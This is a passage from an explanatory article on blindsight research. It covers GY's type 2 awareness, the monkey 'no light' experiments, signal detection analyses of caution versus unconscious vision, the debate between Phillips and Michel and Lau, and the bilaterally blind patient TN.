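Weiskrantz replied in a letter that blindsight was Zeki's "bête noire" and that the review was "destructive and snide". He said Zeki had ignored the ten years of work with DB, which had already shown that a patient could discriminate without awareness under some conditions and with an odd kind of awareness under others. He called sorting out these conditions "a natural outcome" of that work. He also cited another patient, FS, who never acknowledged any awareness when making his discriminations.

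Weiskrantz was right about the history, because he had reported DB's "feelings" in the 1986 book, seven years before the study that had supposedly forced the retreat. But researchers had not treated the feelings as very important. According to Brogaard, they originally looked for conditions that would eliminate the awareness, and eliminating it sometimes improved performance. Zeki was also right that the question had changed. Once everyone accepted that GY was sometimes aware of things in his blind field, the main issue became whether he was seeing them.

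### Is type 2 awareness visual?

GY's own descriptions do not settle this. He first described the experience as seeing a shadow. Later he said that it was a feeling that something had happened and that the shadow had been a metaphor. Later still he described it as "a black shadow moving on a black background", which he said was the best he could do. Other patients have mentioned "visual pin pricks" and "white halos", or compared the experience to waving a hand in front of closed eyes. They often use visual words like these while denying that they are seeing.

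Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth tried a more direct method in 2001. They showed GY a moving bar in his blind field and looked for a stimulus in his good field that would seem the same to him. Blurred or otherwise degraded stimuli seemed different, though they should have matched if his blind field simply gave him a poor version of normal vision. A moving texture with very low contrast was a better match. Stoerig and Barth concluded that GY's experience was visual but "enormously reduced in phenomenal content", and Zeki called this another grievous blow to blindsight.

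The experiment is good evidence that GY could compare the two experiences, which would be strange if one of them were just a hunch. But he might match things across the two sides without experiencing them in the same way. Kentridge describes a 1999 study by Morland and colleagues in which GY adjusted lights and moving patterns in his blind field to match ones on his good side. He matched color and speed almost as accurately as a person with normal sight, but couldn't match brightness at all. When Morland's team asked whether the colors looked like normal red or green, GY replied, "Nothing is the same; I just know I can do this match." Stoerig and Barth asked how the experience seemed to him, so their result is harder to explain away than Morland's, but it too comes from GY alone.

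Kentridge thinks type 2 awareness is probably not like vision. When a patient presses the "aware" key, he may only mean that his answer felt like more than a guess. If he has an experience, it presumably comes from the abilities that remain in type 1 blindsight, which are very unlike normal sight. DB could tell an X from an O, but he could not tell an upward-pointing triangle from a downward-pointing one made of the same lines. When a black bar on a gray background grows upward and the new part is white, a person with normal sight sees upward motion, but a blindsight patient reports downward motion. Kentridge suspects that an experience built from such fragments would be "visually unintelligible", and that this is why patients won't call it seeing.

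One weakness of this argument is that an experience could be very unlike normal sight and still be visual. In a 2015 paper that he and Kentridge summarize, Foley counts an experience as visual if it results from light entering the eye and the brain processes it along visual pathways in a way that also occurs in normal vision. He thinks type 2 blindsight passes this test.

In 2011 and 2012, Brogaard argued that every visual experience includes some color, counting black, white and gray. Since people with type 2 blindsight are aware of movement without any color, she concluded that they must be having a conscious thought about the movement instead of a visual experience. Brogaard later changed her mind. Macpherson doubts that every visual experience includes color. When you look at a cat behind a picket fence, you have a sense of the whole cat, including the parts behind the slats, but you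 don't experience any color in those parts. If people can perceive shape without color in this way, then type 2 awareness could be visual, though Macpherson doesn't claim to have shown that it is.

By 2015 Brogaard held that type 2 awareness is sometimes visual. GY's awareness often corresponds to something really in front of him and increases with his ability to discriminate it, as visual experience normally does. But it lacks detail: a person normally sees a particular shade and shape, whereas a type 2 patient is aware only that "something" is moving.

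Much of this disagreement is about the word "visual". GY's awareness is almost automatically visual if the word means "caused by light through the visual system", but GY and DB both say that their awareness is not like ordinary seeing. Stoerig and Barth's method is more promising than either definition because it tests how closely the experience resembles ordinary seeing. Whatever the answer, GY is sometimes aware of moving objects in a part of his visual field for which no one has found any working V1.

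### Monkeys that reported "no light"

Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig devised a test of whether monkeys can also have blindsight, as Humphrey had suspected Helen did, and published their results in 1995. Like the commentary keys, their method required two separate responses, one to show what the monkey could do with a stimulus and another to show how the monkey classified it.

The experimenters used monkeys that had lost V1 on one side, leaving them with one blind half-field and one good one. They first confirmed that the monkeys could locate patches of light in the blind field very well. Then they trained the monkeys on a different task in the good field. A light appeared on some trials, in random order, and the monkeys learned to press a separate panel when there was no light. Finally, the experimenters added trials with a light in the blind field. The monkeys consistently pressed the "no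 light" panel, even though they had located such lights earlier.

This is what a patient does when he points accurately at a light but says he saw nothing. It also weakens the old assumption that monkeys without V1 consciously see what they respond to, while people without V1 don't.

But the monkeys had learned what the panel meant only from trials in the good field. If a light on the blind side gave them a faint or peculiar experience, it might have seemed more like the trials with no light than like the bright patches they knew. Weiskrantz could tell GY to report any experience, however slight, but nobody could give a monkey that instruction. The monkeys' "no light" response is therefore closer to a patient's "no" in a perimetry test than to GY's answers on the commentary keys.

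## Unconscious vision or weak conscious vision: the dispute from 1997 to 2026

When GY used the commentary keys to report no awareness, he may have experienced nothing, or he may have had an experience too faint or strange for him to report. The 1983 critics had suspected that he had such an experience, and from 1997 on, researchers used signal detection theory to test this.

### How caution can imitate blindsight

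The theory assumes that every trial produces an internal signal of some strength, even when there is no stimulus, because the nervous system is noisy. The strengths form a bell curve on blank trials and a second one, shifted upward, on trials with a stimulus. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The person says "yes" when the signal is stronger than his response criterion.

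Suppose that d′ is 1.5 and the person is very cautious, with a criterion 3 standard deviations above the center of the blank curve. Let Φ(x) stand for the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its center. The share of stimuli to which he says "yes" is

1 − Φ(3 − 1.5) = 1 − Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percent. He says "yes" to only about 0.1 percent of the blanks. On a perimetry chart he would look almost completely blind.

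Now suppose the stimulus appears in one of two time intervals and he has to say which. He can simply pick the interval with the stronger signal, so his criterion doesn't matter. The interval with the stimulus is ahead by 1.5 on average, but both signals vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The share of trials he gets right is

Φ(1.5/√2) ≈ Φ(1.06) ≈ 0.86.

So a person who denies seeing 93 percent of the stimuli can still score 86 percent in forced choice, even with only one kind of vision. The same reasoning applies to a patient who says there was no line and then guesses its direction correctly, because the signal can be too weak for a "yes" and still favor horizontal over vertical.

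The theory leaves open whether a person experiences anything when the signal falls below his criterion, and much of the later dispute is about this.

### Azzopardi and Cowey's test

A cautious criterion reduces the number of "yes" answers, but it doesn't reduce d′ as long as it stays constant. To calculate d′ from yes-no answers, researchers convert the share of stimuli and the share of blanks that got a "yes" into standard deviations, then subtract the second from the first. In the example, these values are −1.5 and −3, so d′ is 1.5. With a much bolder criterion of 1, they would be 0.5 and −1, and d′ would still be 1.5. Forced choice also gives a d′ of 1.5. If GY was only being cautious, his d′ should therefore have been the same in both tasks.

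In 1997, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's d′ for static stimuli in his blind field was higher in forced choice than in yes-no detection, while people with normal sight showed no such gap. Brogaard and Gatzia, in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, describe a 1998 follow-up with stationary black and white stripes, in which GY was more sensitive in forced choice at all four contrasts tested, from 65 to 95 percent. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same gap in two monkeys that had lost V1 on one side and answered with eye movements. The monkeys showed no gap for very faint stimuli in their normal visual field.

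These results suggested that forced choice draws on information that never reaches conscious detection. But the 1998 study also supported the critics. GY was very cautious in the yes-no task, with a criterion 1.867 standard deviations above the neutral point midway between the two curves. With a d′ of 1, a person with that criterion would say "yes" to about 9 percent of stimuli and still get 76 percent right in forced choice. For moving stimuli, d′ was the same in both tasks, so Azzopardi and Cowey concluded that caution could fully explain blindsight for motion.

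This left the static stimuli to explain, and in 2001 Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that GY's criterion for them might be unstable. If the criterion in the example varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, its variation adds to that of the signal. The total spread in the yes-no task becomes √(1² + 1²) = √2, and the measured d′ falls from 1.5 to 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. Forced choice still gives 1.5 because the person compares the two intervals with each other and not with a criterion. GY's answers to some stimuli also depended on his previous answer, as Azzopardi and Cowey expected if he was struggling to keep his criterion steady.

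An unstable criterion could therefore produce the gap with only one signal. This fits the numbers well, but it doesn't explain why GY's criterion was unstable for static stimuli and not for moving ones.

### Asking for more than yes or no

Morten Overgaard and his colleagues looked for faint experiences by changing the answers available to the patient. In *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008), they tested GR, a 31-year-old woman who had lost sight in the upper right part of her visual field after a hemorrhage. A triangle, circle or square appeared, and she said whether she had seen it and then which shape it was. Of 33 shapes in the blind area, she called 7 "seen" and identified 6 correctly. She called the other 26 "unseen" and identified 12 correctly.

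The team then repeated the test with a four-point scale: not seen, weak glimpse, almost clear image, and clear image. GR's accuracy on the blind side rose with the clarity she reported, much as it did on her good side. Her "clear image" answers closely matched her earlier "seen" answers, so she had apparently been saying "unseen" for anything less than clear. The team concluded that she had degraded conscious vision.

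However, the first test hardly established that GR had blindsight. Someone guessing among three shapes would get about 9 of 26 right on average, and 12 or more about 12 percent of the time. The scale may have shown that GR's reports matched her vision, but she had shown no clear unconscious ability to explain away.

Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, also objected that GR's shapes varied in position and duration. Her "unseen" shapes might have been the ones that appeared briefly in the worst places. They ran a larger version of the experiment with SL, a 45-year-old woman. A stroke had completely destroyed her left V1. In the first experiment, SL judged one feature at a time, such as whether a patch was red or green, and said whether she had seen the feature or guessed. She completed 320 trials per feature. The second experiment kept the same stimuli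 and added blanks, harder stimuli and the four-point scale.

| Feature | First experiment: correct when "guessing" | Second: trials with some experience | Second: correct with no experience | Second: correct with a brief glimpse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 57% | 61% | 55% | 53% |
| Color | 60% | 58% | 50% | 51% |
| Contrast | 61% | 99% | too few trials | 66% |
| Moving stripes | 53% | 40% | 53% | 48% |
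| Moving bar | 55% | 67% | 47% | 51% |

In the first experiment, SL's "guesses" were better than chance on everything except the moving stripes. In the second, she beat chance only on contrast, where she almost always reported some experience. She was 77 percent correct when she reported an almost clear experience. Mazzi and colleagues concluded that SL's ability depended on conscious vision.

This is convincing for contrast. But for orientation, color and the moving bar, SL's ability to discriminate disappeared along with the blindsight in the second experiment, so the scale could not show that this ability had been conscious. The blanks and harder stimuli may have changed how she approached the task.

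### Equal accuracy, unequal awareness

A patient may report less awareness on his blind side simply because he sees less there. To control for this, Persaud and colleagues (2011) weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he discriminated equally well on both sides. According to the magazine Discover, he was right about 75 percent of the time on each side. He reported awareness on 43 percent of trials on the good side and 3 percent on the blind side.

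GY also bet money on his answers. An earlier betting experiment had suggested that he didn't know when he was right, but he might just have disliked losing money. In 2011 he placed high bets equally often on both sides, which makes that explanation less likely. His high bets were a poorer guide to whether he was right on the blind side, however. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, take this to mean that GY knew he was doing well overall but couldn't tell which of his answers were good. (Lau was one of the researchers on the 2011 experiment.)

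### Phillips's case for degraded conscious vision

The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is conscious vision that is severely degraded and unlike normal sight, and that patients deny it because they use a cautious criterion for saying they see something. Phillips considers this the simpler theory because it needs only one visual signal and a criterion, which any account of vision already includes. The usual view adds a second, unconscious signal.

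If he is right, changing the question should change what patients report. Stoerig and Barth mapped GY's blind field twice with the same bright spot. He responded almost only near the center of his vision when told to press a button if he *saw* something, but over large parts of the blind field when told to press if he was *aware* of something. Weiskrantz had described a similar change in another patient, EY, in 1980. In a 1997 experiment, GY knew where a black disc would flash and detected it on 97 or 98 percent of trials at two locations. He reported awareness on more than 60 percent of them and said he was "seeing a lot".

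Phillips has to explain why someone with conscious vision would call himself blind. His best evidence comes from experiments that Alexander and Cowey published in 2010. GY could tell a red patch from a green one almost perfectly, but not when the patch came into view slowly. He could tell red from blue 92 percent of the time, but only 48 percent when he kept his eyes closed until the patch had appeared. He seemed to be responding to how much a sudden change stood out, and he said that red "produced a stronger feeling" than green. Phillips concludes that the blind field contains no colors, shapes or objects, only places that stand out from their surroundings. Someone with this kind of vision could honestly say he doesn't see anything.

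GY's odd descriptions also have parallels in normal vision. When two discs flash one after the other with the right timing, people with normal sight notice something dark moving between them but cannot say what shape it is. Their experience is a lot like the black shadow on a black background that GY described. GY once said that his awareness of some faint stimuli should score "minus one or minus two", which makes little sense if none of them gave him any experience.

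Phillips adds that GY had social reasons to be cautious. He had thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, he read the research about himself, and laboratories flew him around the world because he supposedly responded to things he couldn't see.

On this view, the matched-performance experiments don't show a loss of consciousness. A color-blind driver can tell a red traffic light from a green one by its position as accurately as anyone else, but the lights don't look to him the way they look to other people. Equal scores on the two sides of GY's visual field could likewise come from very different experiences, and he might call only one of them awareness.

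Phillips has a similar answer to a 2008 experiment in which Persaud and Cowey asked GY to choose the place where a striped pattern did *not* appear. When a high-contrast pattern appeared on his blind side, he wrongly chose its real location 62 percent of the time, almost as often as when he was supposed to choose it (64 percent). Persaud and Cowey argued that he would have avoided the pattern if he had been conscious of it. Phillips replies that GY may have picked whichever place gave the stronger impression, and switched to the other place only when he was sure he saw the pattern. With a very cautious criterion, he would seldom have switched.

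Phillips makes a strong case that blindsight patients have more awareness than their "no" answers suggest, but his argument is less convincing as an account of every correct guess. He concedes that the way some stimuli stand out cannot easily explain all of DB's abilities, and suggests that DB, who recovered some sight, may not be a pure case of blindsight.

### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of some stimuli. They think the important cases involve static, slow or low-contrast stimuli, and that the question is whether patients answer correctly *because of* what they experience. A patient who has only a vague sense that something appeared can't use it to tell whether a line was vertical or horizontal.

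They think SL, in Mazzi's experiment, seems to have been aware that something was there without being aware of the feature she was judging. She was at chance on four of the five features, yet she reported some experience on more than half of the trials on average, though on only 40 percent for the moving stripes. *Lights from the Dark*, a 2017 study of SL, supports their reading. She could judge the orientation of moving stripes better than chance, but she reported the same vague sensation for moving and still stripes and no experience of their features.

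The argument is weaker for tasks like GY's red and green patches. A patient choosing between only two answers doesn't need to experience color if one answer reliably comes with a stronger feeling than the other. Michel and Lau would have to show that patients succeed without such a difference.

They also question what "aware" means when GY presses a button. He may have learned that bodily effects of a stimulus, such as an eye movement, tend to occur when something is there. He would then know that a light had appeared without having any visual experience of it. In the matching experiment, Stoerig and Barth found no stimulus on GY's good side that resembled his awareness of a *static* stimulus on the blind side, and anything visible was "no match at all".

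Michel and Lau also object to the criterion itself. Tiredness or a cautious personality can't explain the 2011 result, because GY was tested on both sides in the same experiment and bet equally freely on each. Phillips can answer that the two sides felt different. But GY's reports also changed within the blind field when experimenters altered the contrast, speed or location, without matching changes in his accuracy. Michel and Lau think it is ad hoc to suppose that the experience became less "visual" each time. They also cite evidence that people with normal sight are bad at keeping separate criteria for different locations.

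Phillips suggests that patients' criterion for static stimuli is unstable because they rely on their good side in daily life, and so have no past experience to steady their judgments about the blind side. Michel and Lau reply that this should affect moving stimuli too, unless patients use the blind field for motion in everyday life, for which they know of no evidence. They propose that GY's criterion is steady for motion because he is sometimes conscious of it, and varies for static stimuli because he has no experience of them to base it on. Their account explains the difference between moving and static stimuli better than Phillips's does, but nobody has tested it directly.

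Their most important point is that, besides a criterion for what to report, the brain might have a perceptual criterion, a level that a signal has to reach before it produces any experience. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is around, but this doesn't make people see faint elephants. After V1 damage, signals might be strong enough to guide a guess but remain below this level. GY would then say "no" because he experienced nothing, and his answers would look just like those of a cautious person with faint experiences.

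Some independent evidence supports the existence of criteria of this kind. In a 2019 experiment with mice, Jin and Glickfeld changed the activity of V1 neurons and shifted the animals' measured criterion with little effect on their sensitivity. They varied the activity unpredictably from one presentation to the next, probably too quickly for the mice to have changed their strategy. Phillips doubts that a separate perceptual criterion exists. He also argues that changing "see" to "aware" in the instructions is more naturally understood as affecting how GY answers than what GY experiences.

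Phillips is probably right about that change, but one shift in reporting doesn't prove that every correct guess was based on an experience. Signal detection measurements cannot decide between the two theories on their own, because both predict the same "yes" and "no" answers. Forced choice removes bias from the measurement of what GY can detect, but the evidence that he is *unaware* still comes from his reports. This weakens Brogaard and Gatzia's argument that forced choice rules out Phillips's view by removing bias.

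### Patient TN and access without sensation

Nearly everyone in this dispute has relied on patients who see normally on one side, which allows a comparison with whatever vision remains on the other. This comparison is impossible with the patient TN because, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception*, two strokes 36 days apart destroyed his visual cortex on both sides when he was 52. He walks with a stick and needs someone to guide him, and extensive earlier tests found no sign of visual awareness. In 2008, however, Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues reported that he could walk down a corridor and avoid the obstacles in it without help.

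De Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna later observed TN in less formal settings. In *On the bright side of blindsight* (2024, in the journal's 2025 volume), they report that he could detect colored objects, especially red ones. Detection was slow and took effort, but he said he was fully aware of the color. This fits neither type 1 nor type 2 blindsight, because he was aware of the color itself. Humphrey adds that TN commented unprompted on what he detected, while maintaining that he had no visual sensations anywhere.

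TN's case is evidence against the common claim that blindsight appears only when an experimenter forces a guess. But the observations of TN were informal, so they are weaker evidence than GY's thousands of controlled trials. They also don't establish what TN's awareness is like. Phillips could say that someone who is aware of red is seeing it, however poorly.

In 2025 Humphrey proposed another interpretation. He distinguishes cognitive consciousness, in which information is available for thinking and choosing, from phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of a sensation such as the redness of red. On his account, TN has access to visual information but no visual sensation. This would explain TN's apparently contradictory reports, and perhaps also why GY was "aware" of spots he didn't "see".

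Humphrey now thinks Helen may have had this kind of access too. In his old films she stops at an obstacle, leans left, leans right, and then goes left. She stares at a peanut just out of reach, gets ready to extend her arm, and holds back. He argues that she could choose between options only if she was cognitively conscious of them. That is plausible if consciousness just means having information available for a choice, but her hesitation doesn't show whether she had sensations. Humphrey assumes she had none because her condition resembled human blindsight, which is the point Phillips disputes.

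Humphrey also has to explain why most patients seem to have so little access to what they detect. He suggests that normal vision on the good side dominates and keeps them from noticing what the blind side detects. If so, people who have lost V1 on both sides should report more awareness than people who have lost it on one. TN fits this prediction now, but the earlier formal tests found no awareness in him, though he had already lost V1 on both sides. De Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna think formal testing may miss abilities like his. According to the BPS Research Digest, they want researchers to re-examine other blindsight patients.
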